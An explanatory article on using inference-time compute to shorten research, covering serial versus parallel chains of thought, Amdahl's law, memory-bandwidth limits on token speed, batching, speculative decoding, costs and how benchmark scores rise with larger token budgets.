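# Doing long research in a short time by scaling a model's thinking at inference

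## What does it mean to do long research in a short time?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. Since 2024, companies such as OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, have trained these models to work through hard problems at length before answering. Researchers now give them real research tasks, such as proving a theorem, analysing data or writing the code for an experiment. Because a model is software, whoever runs it can put it on faster chips, let it work on one problem for days, or start thousands of copies. Doing long research in a short time means using these options to do in days or hours what takes people months or years.

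How far research can be shortened depends on what it involves. Faster chips speed up the thinking, but a cell culture takes just as long to grow.

### How a language model thinks

A model reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly three quarters of an English word. To write, it uses all the text so far to compute which token is likely to come next, adds one, and repeats. Running a trained model in this way is called inference. Training is the earlier process that sets the model's internal numbers. The computation used during inference is called inference compute, or test-time compute. In *Categories of Inference-Time Scaling for Improved LLM Reasoning*, Raschka (2026) uses "inference-time scaling" for every method that uses more inference compute and time to get better answers.

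Extra computation helps because a model that must answer at once has little room to work through the problem. In OpenAI's October 2024 talk *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the researcher Giambattista Parascandolo recalled a 2021 test of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model. Researchers asked it how many kilos of potatoes a shop sold if it sold 29 bags in the morning and 17 in the afternoon, at 7 kilos a bag. GPT-3 answered 46, the number of bags. When the researchers told it to think first, it wrote out 203 kilos for the morning and 119 for the afternoon and got the right answer, 322, with no new training.

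A chain of thought is text that a model writes for itself on the way to an answer. It works partly because it lets the model carry out more steps in sequence. The transformer, the network design behind most language models, has a fixed number of layers, so a single pass through it can carry out only a fixed number of sequential steps, but each token fed back in as input adds another pass.

GPT-3's chains of thought were short and unreliable. A reasoning model is a language model trained to produce long and useful ones, mostly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good results. According to *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, o1 learned in this way to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and drop an approach that was failing. An agent is a reasoning model running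 in a loop with tools, such as a browser, a file system or something that runs code. A team, which the press often calls a swarm, is several agents that share one task and can exchange messages or results.

### Three ways to get more thinking into an hour

The simplest way is to increase serial speed, the number of tokens per second that a single chain of thought produces. The essay *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts with a demonstration of Cerebras chips running a Llama model at 1,500 tokens per second. An hour at that rate yields 5.4 million tokens, or about four million words. The essay then lists ten ways to go faster, from shorter chains of thought to chips with the model's weights wired in, and describes 2025 technology as far from the physical limits. This is informed speculation, since nobody has combined all ten.

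A second way is to get more out of the chain at the same speed, either by having the model use its tokens better or by giving it more of them. More tokens at the same speed take more wall-clock time, the real-world time between the start of a task and its end. In a 2025 Latent Space interview, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, Noam Brown, who works on reasoning at OpenAI, described the plan to go from three minutes of thinking to three hours, then three days, then three weeks. He saw two limits. Longer thinking costs more money, and a laboratory that wants to test a model on three-week problems has to wait at least three weeks for each test. He also thought people paid too little attention to how newer models do more with the same compute.

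The third way is to run many chains at once. The chains can all work on the same question, with a vote or a checker to pick the answer, or they can split a larger task, as a team of agents does. This raises throughput, the number of tokens per second that a set of chips produces across all its chains. Throughput can rise a thousandfold without any single chain running faster.

Brown (2026) compared the second and third ways in a Stanford lecture, *RL for LLMs*. Brown said that a chain of thought is "inherently serial", so the delay eventually becomes the bottleneck, while parallel methods such as voting reduce the delay but use compute less efficiently.

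### Why copies cannot shorten a chain of dependent steps

A proof might have four parts. Part A takes three days. Part B takes five and builds on A. Part C takes four and doesn't depend on the other parts. Part D takes two and needs both B and C. One mathematician finishes in 14 days. Two finish in ten, because one of them can do C while the other works through A and B. A thousand mathematicians also need ten. The sequence A, B, D is the critical path, the longest series of steps that must be done in order, and it sets the shortest possible wall-clock time.

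If one mathematician could think ten times as fast, the 14 days would become 1.4, and two such people would finish in one day. Higher serial speed shortens every step, including those on the critical path, while more copies only reduce the time spent on work that can be done in parallel with it. Longer thinking adds steps. Using tokens better can shorten the path somewhat, because a chain of thought that wanders less needs fewer steps, but each remaining step takes as long as before.

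Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) make the same point with Sudoku in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*. A solver can fill many blanks in an easy puzzle independently, but in a hard puzzle each blank depends on others. Many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as one hard puzzle, but extra processors only speed up solving the easy ones.

Their formal definition of parallel and serial problems comes from circuit theory, where width is how many operations run at once and depth is how many must run in sequence. A problem counts as parallel if it can be solved by a circuit whose width grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size and whose depth grows no faster than some fixed power of the logarithm of that size. Any other problem is inherently serial. For an input of a million items, the base-2 logarithm is about 20, so a parallel problem might need a few hundred steps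 in sequence where a serial one needs a million.

Liu and colleagues hypothesise that answering mathematical questions is inherently serial, as are predicting how colliding bodies move and making decisions in sequence. They rely on a belief, held by most complexity theorists but unproved, that some problems a computer can solve in reasonable time do not parallelise. They limit the claim to the hardest cases of a problem, so a parallel method may handle most of the cases that come up in practice, and an approximate answer may be available in parallel where an exact one is not. A particular theorem can split into independent lemmas even if theorems in general do not. The only way to find out how a given project splits is to examine it, and the loss from dividing up real work (later summarised in a single number, the parallelisation exponent) has to be measured.

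### Amdahl's law

Much research also contains steps that no thinking speed touches at all: a chemical reaction, a training run, a year of observations. The computer designer Gene Amdahl presented the relevant argument in 1967, about computers. If p is the share of the original time that goes to the part being improved, and s is the factor by which that part speeds up, then the whole job speeds up by

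S = 1/((1−p) + p/s)

If a 100-day project consists of 60 days of thinking and 40 days of waiting for experiments, making the thinking 30 times faster cuts the 60 days to two and the whole project to 42. In the formula, p is 0.6 and s is 30, so S = 1/(0.4 + 0.02), or about 2.4. Making the thinking 60 times faster instead of 30 would save one more day. Even infinitely fast thinking would leave the 40 days of waiting, so S for this project can't exceed 1/0.4, or 2.5.

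The overall speedup depends heavily on p. If 99% of the project is thinking, the same thirtyfold speedup makes the whole project about 23 times faster. Pure mathematics is close to this case. Judging any claim of compressed research therefore starts with the share of the original time spent thinking, which people seldom record.

The arithmetic rests on two assumptions. The first is that thinking and waiting don't overlap. If a team plans its next study while the current one runs, the shares have to be calculated from the critical path rather than from total hours worked. The second is that the project stays fixed. The computer scientist John Gustafson objected in 1988 that problems tend to grow with the machines available. In the example, a team could still spend 60 days thinking, but at 30 times the speed, and so have 1,800 days' worth of thought to go with the same 40 days of experiments.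 The project would take just as long but might produce better results.

How much extra thinking improves research depends on whether the model has anything to work on. Brown, whose job is to scale up thinking, said in the Latent Space interview that researchers can run some experiments in parallel, but for many they have to see one result before they can choose the next. He called this perhaps the strongest case for slow AI progress.

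### Where the idea comes from

The idea is older than language models. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) asked readers to imagine a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than their captors. Over years of their own time, the prisoner would surely find a way out. Vinge considered this "fast thinking" form of superintelligence only "weak superhumanity".

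The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave it its usual name, speed superintelligence, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He distinguished it from collective superintelligence, in which many smaller minds work together, and quality superintelligence, which can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot. Milan's *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024) reproduces the best-known passage, in which a computer emulation of a human brain running at 10,000 times normal speed writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running at a million times normal speed does a millennium of intellectual work in one working day. The arithmetic is about right, since five hours at 10,000 times normal speed is equivalent to nearly six years. But these estimates assume that p is 1. At 10,000 times normal speed, a one-week experiment would feel like about 190 years to the mind waiting for it. Bostrom recognized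 this problem, and describes a fast mind watching a falling teacup for what feels like hours.

Teams of agents correspond to Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, illustrates the weakness of this form with the example of looking for a fact on the internet. A person running at ten times normal speed would find it ten times sooner, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one. The summary also says that groups have an advantage in their mix of knowledge and approaches, though a single fast system could in principle try varied approaches one after another.

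Vinge and Bostrom asked what would happen if a mind that could already do research sped up. Language models, by contrast, were fast from the start but gained little from extra time. In the OpenAI talk, Parascandolo said that GPT-2 could solve roughly the same problems in months as in milliseconds, and that much the same was true of GPT-3 and GPT-4.

OpenAI released o1 in September 2024 as a first answer to that problem. It reported that its earlier GPT-4o model solved an average of 12% of the problems on the AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each problem and 83% with a vote over 64 attempts. The launch results therefore used both longer chains and parallel chains. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new 'o1' model thinks longer to give smarter answers* reported at the time that o1 thought for seconds, but that OpenAI wanted future models to think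 for hours, days or even weeks, at a price that a new drug or a proof of the Riemann hypothesis might justify.

These figures are now out of date, and so are the early worries about cost. *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, a forum post from early 2025, noted that o1's successor o3 could cost about $3,000 per puzzle at its highest setting, and concluded that huge numbers of fast copies looked less likely in the near term. The same post estimated that inference costs were falling about tenfold a year, which meant its conclusion would not hold for long. In his 2026 lecture, Brown said that thinking time had risen from seconds for o1 to minutes for o3, hours for the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and days or weeks with current scaffolds, the software that keeps a model supplied with tools and tasks. By then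 laboratories were also running large teams of agents on shared tasks. Brown, who works for a company that sells inference, forecasts billions of persistent agents that specialise and pass on knowledge as people do.

### Sooner, or out of reach before

"A year of research in a day" can mean getting a result early that people would have reached anyway, or getting one that nobody could have reached before. Writers often go from the first claim to the second, but speed alone supports only the first.

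A mind needs a certain ability before extra thinking time helps it. In 1993, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would reach any human insight after a thousand years of doggy living. In the Latent Space interview, Brown similarly describes a pigeon that thinks about chess for a thousand years and gets no better at it. He doubts that the methods behind o1 would have done much for GPT-2. Missing information is a separate obstacle. A model that does not know when somebody was born, and cannot look it up, may improve its guess by thinking but will not arrive at the date.

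Above that threshold, the two claims become harder to tell apart. Andrew Wiles spent seven years on the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, about as long as anyone can give to a single problem. A problem that needed 500 years of one person's attention would be solvable in principle but not in practice. At 10,000 times human speed, it would take 18 days. Bostrom's chapter, as *Superintelligence 5* summarises it, adds an indirect route in which a mind that is merely fast might design a better one, because each form of superintelligence could eventually build the others.

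It therefore matters what we compare the model with. o1 solved AIME problems that GPT-4o could not, but the people who set those problems already knew the answers. An open problem is harder to judge because nobody knows how long people would have taken to solve it. When OpenAI made its claim about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in September 2026, mathematicians had worked on those equations for generations and might have needed many more years or only a few.

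## How fast can one chain of thought run, and how many can run at once?

An ordinary commercial service runs a chain of thought at a few dozen tokens per second. *InferenceX v2* (Patel, Quilici and Shan, 2026) compared the companies that sell access to DeepSeek R1, an open Chinese reasoning model, and found a median speed of about 35 tokens per second. At that rate a chain writes about three million tokens in a day. Specialised systems run ten or even forty times faster but cost more. The limits come mostly from moving data rather than from arithmetic, so running a thousand chains at once is much easier than running one chain a thousand times as fast.

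### Why each token takes time

A model has to write tokens in order because each new token depends on all the earlier ones. But when it reads a question, all the words already exist, so the chips can process them together. Engineers call the reading phase prefill and the writing phase decoding.

During decoding, the chip spends most of its time fetching numbers from memory. A model's weights, the numbers set in training, take up too much space to stay in the part of the chip that calculates. For every token, the chip has to fetch all the weights again from the memory beside it, using each one for a multiplication and an addition and then dropping it to make room for the next. According to *LLM inference speed of light* (2024), Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 590 operations on 8-bit numbers in the time it takes to fetch one byte. If each weight takes one byte, decoding needs only two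 operations per byte, so the calculating part of the chip is idle more than 99% of the time.

The chip also has to fetch the stored context. For every earlier token the model keeps a set of intermediate results, so that it needn't compute them again, and it normally consults them for each new token. (Engineers call this store the KV cache.) Together these give a lower bound:

time per token ≥ (bytes of weights read + bytes of stored context read) / memory bandwidth

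Bandwidth here means the number of bytes the chips can fetch per second. *Human-Less LLM Serving* (2026) gives the example of a model with 7 billion weights at two bytes each, which takes up 14 GB. An Nvidia A100 fetches about 2 TB per second, so each token takes at least 7 milliseconds and a single chain can generate at most about 145 tokens per second. The chip's arithmetic speed alone would allow on the order of 10,000 tokens per second.

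Large models run on several chips, whose bandwidths add up. A server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips can fetch 64 TB per second in total, according to *InferenceX Articles* (2026), a series of benchmark reports from the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis. If a model needs 50 GB of weights for each token, fetching them takes 50/64,000 of a second, or 0.78 milliseconds. That caps a single chain with a short context at 1,280 tokens per second.

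### Why real systems fall short of the bound

When several chips share a model, each holds a slice of every layer, and they must combine their partial results before the next step can begin. Erdil (2025) calculated how long these exchanges take in *Inference economics of language models*, written for Epoch AI, an AI research institute. An ordinary transformer needs four exchanges per layer, and with Nvidia's standard communication software each takes at least 6.8 microseconds, however little data it carries. The 70-billion-weight version of Llama, Meta's open model, has 80 layers, so each token requires 320 exchanges, which take at least 2.2 milliseconds in total. Even with infinitely fast memory, the model couldn't generate more than about 460 tokens per second on such a system.

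Adding chips shortens the time spent fetching data from memory but lengthens the time chips spend exchanging data, so beyond a certain number the chain slows down again. Erdil estimates that Llama 3 70B runs fastest on about 24 H100s. In a simplified version of the same calculation, top speed grows only with the cube root of memory bandwidth, so doubling the speed takes eight times the bandwidth.

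Software adds delays of its own. A chip normally runs a language model as thousands of small programs that start one after another, and at high speeds, starting and stopping them takes longer than the computation itself. SemiAnalysis calculated that GLM-5, an open model with 744 billion weights, needs only about 21 GB of them per token at four bits each, so the memory in eight B200s could in theory support 3,047 tokens per second. The fastest conventional setup in SemiAnalysis's benchmark reached 256. TileRT, which merges the whole decoding process into a single program that runs continuously, reached 494 on eight B200s. TileRT used 8-bit weights, which doubles the bytes per token and lowers the theoretical maximum to about 1,520, so it reached roughly a third of the speed the memory would allow.

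Long contexts slow a chain down further. Llama 3 70B stores about a third of a megabyte for every token of context, or 33 GB for 100,000 tokens, while its weights at one byte each take 70 GB. A chain with that much history runs about a third slower than one that has just begun. Research agents usually have long contexts, since they keep the files they have read and the results of everything they have tried. A new SemiAnalysis benchmark, which replays recorded sessions of coding agents, has a median input of 140,000 tokens.

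Designers have found ways to shrink the store, and its size now differs a lot between models. *RoofLang* (2026) modelled two recent models on 64 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 9.6 times the peak output of GLM-5.3 at contexts of 64,000 tokens and 16.7 times at a million, mainly because it moves less data per token. The peak outputs are calculated upper limits, and a real system can fall well short of its limit, as GLM-5 shows.

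### Sharing the fetch

A chip can use each weight it fetches for more than one chain. Batching does this by advancing many chains together, one token each, in a single pass through the weights. *Sustained 70B-Class AWQ Inference on a Single NVIDIA L20* (2026) measured the effect of batching on one modest chip running a model with about 70 billion weights.

| Chains at once | Total tokens per second | Tokens per second in a slow chain | Longest usual wait for the first token |
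|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.2 | 16.9 | 0.8 s |
| 4 | 57.1 | 15.0 | 2.9 s |
| 8 | 93.4 | 12.1 | 6.1 s |
| 16 | 127.7 | 7.7 | 11.0 s |
| 24 | 120.5 | 5.3 | 37.3 s |

(A slow chain is one at the fifth percentile, and the wait is the 95th percentile.) Going from one chain to four slows each chain by about a tenth and yields three and a half times the total output. With 16 chains, the chip produces nearly eight times as much as with one, but each chain runs at less than half speed. Beyond 16, both total output and speed per chain fall.

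A formula in *SARA* (2026) explains most of the pattern. In simplified form, if N chains share a pass, W is the bytes of weights, C the bytes of stored context per chain and B the bandwidth, then

throughput = N × B / (W + N × C)

All the chains share W, but each has its own C. If the 50 GB model runs on the 64 TB/s server and each chain has 1 GB of context, one chain runs at about 1,250 tokens per second. Fifty chains run at 640 each and produce 32,000 in total, which is about 25 times the output at half the speed per chain. A thousand chains run at 61 each and produce 61,000 in total. The total can't exceed 64,000 however many chains run, because the server must fetch 1 GB of context for every token.

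The L20 measurements show that throughput can fall in practice as N rises, whereas in the formula it always rises, though more and more slowly. *SLIM* (2026) found that with older and smaller models, throughput levelled off well before the chip ran out of memory, while the delay for each chain kept growing.

Most large models now have a mixture-of-experts design, in which each token uses only a few of many blocks of weights, called experts. This makes a single chain faster but complicates batching, because different chains use different experts. If each token uses one expert in eight, chosen at random, Erdil's formula implies that a batch of eight chains reads about two thirds of the experts and a batch of 32 reads nearly all of them. The design therefore saves the largest share of bytes read when a chain runs alone.

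### Does giving up throughput buy speed squared?

An operator can make each chain run faster by using smaller batches and spreading the model over more chips. In *How fast can we perform a forward pass* (2022), the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt calculated that reducing throughput by a factor of k makes each token arrive k² times faster.

Most of the work in a language model is multiplying large tables of weights by a batch of inputs, and each chip can take one square block of a table. Halving the width and height of each block, along with the size of the batch, leaves each chip with an eighth of the work. Chips work at half their previous rate on pieces this small, so they finish in a quarter of the time. The table now takes up four times as many chips, which handle half as many chains of thought at once. Each chain runs four times as fast, but the throughput per chip falls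 by half.

Measurements from 2026 show that speeding up each chain reduces throughput much more than Steinhardt's rule predicts. In one configuration that SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed of each chain from about 25 to 260 tokens per second cut throughput per chip from about 5,900 to 200. Under the rule, that 30-fold cut should have made each chain about 900 times faster, but it made each chain only ten times faster. *Nemotron-Labs-3-Puzzle-75B-A9B* (2026) gives figures for one of Nvidia's own models. On eight B200s, with long outputs, raising the speed of each chain from 100 to 150 tokens per second cut total throughput from 42,601 to 18,047. That is a loss of 58%, compared with the roughly 18% the rule predicts.

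Steinhardt said that the trade works only until fixed delays dominate, but left those delays out of the analysis. Epoch AI's *Inference Economics of Language Models*, a summary of Erdil's work, identifies them as the main reason providers don't serve models much faster. Spreading a model over more chips slows each exchange of data between them, when the operator needs it to be faster. The rule may still hold for slow chains of thought in large batches, but the published measurements don't support it at the speeds that matter here.

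Better software can shift the whole curve. TileRT ran its single chain 2.2 times as fast as a conventional GB300 system ran each of 12 chains, with a third less throughput per chip. That speedup happens to be almost exactly k², but the two systems differ in chips, software and number format, and an operator who already uses TileRT can't repeat the gain.

### Ways to make a single chain faster

Speculative decoding speeds up generation by having a small, fast model guess the next few tokens and the large model check them all in a single pass. This works because a model can process existing tokens in parallel, although it must generate new ones one at a time. The large model accepts a guessed token if its probability for that token, p, is at least the small model's, q, and otherwise accepts it with probability p/q. At the first rejection, it discards the remaining guesses and samples a replacement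 from a corrected distribution, and the small model starts again from there. The resulting text has exactly the same statistical distribution as if the large model had written it alone, so the speedup does not reduce quality.

If the large model accepts each guess with probability α and the small model proposes γ tokens at a time, a round yields (1 − α^γ)/(1 − α) tokens on average, according to Erdil. With α = 0.8 and γ = 4, that is 2.95 tokens. If a pass takes 10 milliseconds in the large model and 1 millisecond in the small one, a round takes 14 milliseconds, or 4.7 milliseconds per token instead of 10. Erdil measured acceptance rates of 0.7 to 0.9 between Llama models of different sizes, and estimated that at equal cost the method makes the 70-billion-weight Llama 66% faster and the 405-billion-weight one twice as fast.

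In multi-token prediction, a common variant, the large model drafts its own next tokens. Wccftech's *Here's How NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra Is Dominating Long Context DeepSeek Workloads* reported that speed per user rose 1.87-fold in a test by LMSYS, an open-source group, which credited this variant for the gain. The test also compared two generations of chips, so part of the gain may come from the hardware.

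Another way to speed up a chain is to read fewer bytes per token. Engineers can store each weight in four bits instead of 16, use fewer experts per token, or train a smaller model. By Erdil's rule of thumb, top speed falls with the square root of a model's size, so a model a quarter as large runs about twice as fast. In 2024 the fastest services on Nvidia chips delivered about 400 tokens per second with the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 and 150 with the 70-billion-weight version, which roughly fits the rule. The Nemotron model above is a compressed version of a larger one, and with long outputs it produced about twice as many tokens in total as the larger model at the same speed per chain. But compression can make a model less capable, and a faster chain doesn't help research if the model can no longer solve the problem.

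Cerebras, Groq and SambaNova make chips that need to move much less data. Cerebras builds its processor from an entire silicon wafer and keeps the weights in memory on the wafer. The processor can fetch them at 21,000 TB per second, over 300 times the rate of the eight-B200 server. The 1,500 tokens per second quoted in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* came from this kind of hardware, running a 70-billion-weight Llama. With that model at one byte per weight, the B200 server couldn't exceed about 910 tokens per second, even if fetching weights were the only thing that took time. The 1,500 figure comes from a demonstration, though, not an independent benchmark like SemiAnalysis's.

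The drawback is that a Cerebras wafer holds only 44 GB, so GLM-5 would need at least nine of them even at four bits per weight. SemiAnalysis also points out that a company that buys special chips has to guess years ahead how many customers will pay for speed, whereas a company with ordinary GPUs can move them between fast and cheap service from hour to hour.

A diffusion language model starts with a stretch of blanks or noise, fills in many tokens in one pass and revises them over several more, rather than writing them in order. If it finishes 200 tokens in 20 passes, it averages ten tokens per pass instead of one. But the model can't fully account for how tokens filled in during the same pass affect each other, so using fewer passes risks incoherent text. That is a bigger worry for a long argument, where each step depends on the one before, than for a short block of routine code.

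### What speed costs

Several companies now sell faster inference as a separate option. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Code, its programming agent. Xiaomi and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, sell UltraSpeed and HighSpeed versions of their models that run on TileRT. According to SemiAnalysis, customers have been willing to pay a premium for such modes, and OpenAI has been evaluating Cerebras and Groq systems to provide one.

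The premium reflects hardware use, since a TileRT server handles one chain at a time and the customer in effect rents all eight chips. Even at $2 per chip-hour, which Erdil assumed for the older H100, running at 494 tokens per second costs about $9 per million tokens. Erdil estimates $1.10 per million for DeepSeek-V3, a comparable but somewhat smaller model, in an efficient setup at 116 tokens per second. Roughly four times the speed therefore costs eight times as much per token, before the provider adds a margin.

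Prices from 2024 suggest that buyers already valued speed highly. To reproduce the speeds that providers chose to offer, Erdil had to assume that a token's value to the customer grows with about the cube of the speed. On that assumption, a customer would pay eight times as much for tokens that arrive twice as fast. Most of those customers were presumably chatting or writing code. A laboratory whose project is held up by a single long chain might pay even more for speed.

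### Tokens and human thought

The popular comparison between a chip's clock speed and a neuron's firing rate is a misleading guide to how fast a model thinks. A chip ticks about a billion times per second and a neuron fires at most a hundred times or so, which seems to make the machine ten million times faster. The forum post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* points out that an A100 needs at least 4.5 microseconds, over 6,000 ticks, for a single matrix multiplication, and a language model needs a couple of hundred of these in a row for every token. The post estimated that large models could hardly exceed 50 tokens per second, but TileRT has since reached ten times that speed. Steinhardt's estimate of 0.7 milliseconds per token, or 1,400 tokens per second, on a large cluster of A100s was too high.

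Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, assumed in *II. From AGI to Superintelligence*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* series (2024), that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. He based this on the pace of an inner monologue and called it a rough order of magnitude. At that rate, an ordinary service running at 35 tokens per second generates tokens 21 times as fast as a person thinks them, TileRT nearly 300 times and the Cerebras demonstration 900 times. An hour of TileRT output would contain as many tokens as seven working weeks of inner monologue.

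Aschenbrenner then estimated how many human researchers the models could match. He expected tens of millions of A100-equivalents for inference by 2027, at about a dollar per chip-hour. At GPT-4 Turbo's price of three cents per thousand tokens, a dollar bought 33,000 tokens, so the fleet would produce around a trillion tokens an hour. A person thinking at 100 tokens a minute gets through 6,000 an hour. Dividing the fleet's hourly output by the person's gives nearly 200 million researcher-equivalents, or 100 million if half the chips go to experiments.

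He added, citing Steinhardt's rule, that the same chips could instead run a million researchers at 100 times human speed. This estimate looks too high. Under the rule, making every chain ten times faster leaves about a thirtieth as many chains, but in the SemiAnalysis measurements the same speedup left about a three-hundredth.

A more basic problem with the headcount is that it leaves out how many tokens a model would need to do a researcher's hour of work. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Sets MLPerf Inference v6.0 Records with Blackwell Ultra Platform* reports that 288 Nvidia chips in four racks served DeepSeek-R1 at 1.56 million tokens per second in an industry benchmark. At 100 tokens a minute per researcher, that output equals 930,000 researchers, but four racks running DeepSeek-R1 don't do the work of that many people. Aschenbrenner had in mind a future model as able as a good researcher, but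 the calculation would still need that model's token count per hour of work.

An inner monologue is also a small part of what a brain does. The clock-speed post puts the brain at about 10^15 operations per second and a large model at 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token. By that measure, a brain has enough compute for 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second, about 600 to 6,000 times Aschenbrenner's figure. So two reasonable ways of converting thought into tokens differ by about three orders of magnitude, and either could be wrong.

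It seems better to compare how long a person and a model take to do the same task equally well. In the replies to the post, one reader claimed that whenever AI has managed a task, it has done it far faster than people. Another countered that in 1997, chess programs on a home computer could match the best humans only with orders of magnitude more time to think.

### How many agents can run, and for how much

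According to Nvidia's Nemotron figures, eight B200s produced enough tokens for roughly 400 simultaneous chains at 100 tokens per second each, or 120 chains at 150, with inputs of 8,000 tokens and outputs of 64,000. The total throughput of the larger benchmark entry, which used 288 chips, would be enough for about 44,000 chains at 35 tokens per second each, but we can't tell from the total how fast individual chains ran.

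Long-running agents need more hardware than this suggests. In the LMSYS long-context test that Wccftech reported, throughput peaked at 226 tokens per second per chip. The benchmark entry, which also ran a DeepSeek model on the same type of chip, averaged 5,400. The tests differ in other ways too, so the gap of more than twentyfold is only a rough guide to how much long contexts reduce throughput. But an agent generates no tokens while it waits for a program to finish, and the chips can serve other agents in the meantime, so a cluster can host more agents than it can generate tokens for at any one moment.

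At Erdil's figures of 116 tokens per second and $1.10 per million tokens, an agent that writes without a break produces ten million tokens a day and costs $11. A thousand agents cost $11,000 a day. These figures cover only chip rental for a late-2024 model with short contexts, not tools or the provider's profit. A current frontier model with a long context would cost more.

The price of a fixed level of ability has fallen quickly, though estimates of the rate vary. Aschenbrenner put the drop at nearly a thousandfold in two years for equal scores on MATH, a set of competition problems. That is about 30-fold a year, while *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* estimated tenfold. A single benchmark probably exaggerates the fall, because developers can train small models to do well on it.

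Some of the fall comes from hardware and software alone. Patel and colleagues measured up to 65 times as many tokens per chip on Nvidia's GB300 racks as on a good H100 system when both used 8-bit numbers, and up to 100 times as many when the newer chips used 4-bit numbers. Over December 2025 and January 2026, better software almost doubled the throughput of AMD's chips running DeepSeek R1 at the same speed per chain.

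The speed of a single chain has improved much more slowly. Erdil calculated that Llama 3 70B could generate at most 105 tokens per second on Nvidia's V100 (2017), 132 on the A100 and 152 on the H100 (2022). At a fixed cost per token, speed rose by about 25% with each generation. Memory bandwidth still grows two- to threefold per generation, but according to SemiAnalysis, the delay before data starts to arrive has not improved at all. Unless software like TileRT or chips like Cerebras's change the trend, a fixed budget will buy many more chains each year, but they will be only slightly faster.

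The largest runs are still expensive, even though tokens have become cheaper. The price of any given ability was already falling when o3 worked on puzzles at $3,000 each, but OpenAI let the model use far more tokens. Epoch AI noted in 2025 that inference revenue at OpenAI and Anthropic was growing at least threefold a year, even as their models became smaller and cheaper than in 2023. At Erdil's price, a single chain that runs for three weeks, the longest in Brown's plan, costs about $230, and a thousand of them cost about $230,000.

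## What does thinking for longer buy?

A chain of thought that runs for three weeks costs a few hundred dollars at Erdil's price. Whether it achieves more than an hour-long chain depends on the problem and on how the developer trained the model. If a model can test its own work, its score can keep rising until it has used tens of millions of tokens, though each equal gain takes several times as many tokens as the last. If it can't, more thinking often adds little and sometimes makes the answer worse.

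### How a model learns to use a long chain

Reinforcement learning works best on problems whose answers a program can check. In a common version, the model makes 16 attempts at the same maths problem, each with its own chain of thought. Suppose four are right. If a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. Training then makes every token in the successful chains a little more likely and every token in the failed ones a little less likely, in proportion to those differences.

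A model can learn to check its work without being shown how. Chains of thought that include a second calculation to check a result reach the right answer more often than those that don't, so training makes such checks more common. For the same reason, the model learns to try a small case first, or to go back to an earlier step when an approach fails. These habits use tokens, so chains tend to get longer as training goes on. Since the reward covers the whole chain, it also strengthens any useless steps in a successful chain, which helps explain why chains of thought ramble.

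The gains are uneven because they depend on being able to check the results. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, credits reinforcement learning with much of the progress in coding and maths. Reinforcement learning is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction.

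### Working past the context limit

A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. A long job soon exceeds this limit, so the software running the model periodically prompts it to summarise its work, replaces the older text with the summary and lets it continue. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested models for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The context window was 200,000 tokens for the smallest of these models, and they triggered the summary step whenever the context passed 130,000 tokens.

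Agents with a file system can also keep notes, such as a table of results or a list of failed approaches. But an agent may retry a failed approach if its summary leaves out why the approach failed, and notes help only if the agent opens the file.

Summaries let McFadyen and colleagues run a single attempt for up to 30 million tokens, 150 times the smallest window. That total includes what the model reads as well as what it writes. An agent rereads its context at every step, so reading probably accounts for much of the total, leaving well under 30 million tokens of thought.

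### How scores rise with tokens

When OpenAI announced o1 in 2024, it published a chart of the model's score on AIME, a school math exam, against the compute the model spent on thinking. The chart covered only that one model and exam. Its points lay close to a straight line on a logarithmic compute axis, so each time the compute was multiplied by the same factor, the score rose by roughly the same amount.

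McFadyen and colleagues tried the same thing with six newer models, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, released between May 2025 and March 2026. They gave each model five attempts at every task under each of two conditions. In one, the model learned after each answer whether it was right; in the other, only that the software had saved the answer. Either way, it could submit new answers up to 999 times. The table compares scores at the budgets that published tests normally allow with scores at the experiment's much larger budgets, averaged over the models and both conditions.

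| Benchmark | Usual budget, tokens | Budget in the experiment | Gain, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (clinical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

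The two software benchmarks gained little because their usual budgets are already large. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, which summarises this line of work, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on them by about 25%. HealthBench, by contrast, barely improved even with 600 times its usual budget. The FrontierMath gain is uncertain because the sample had only 12 problems and the models differed from each other by about as much as the average gain.

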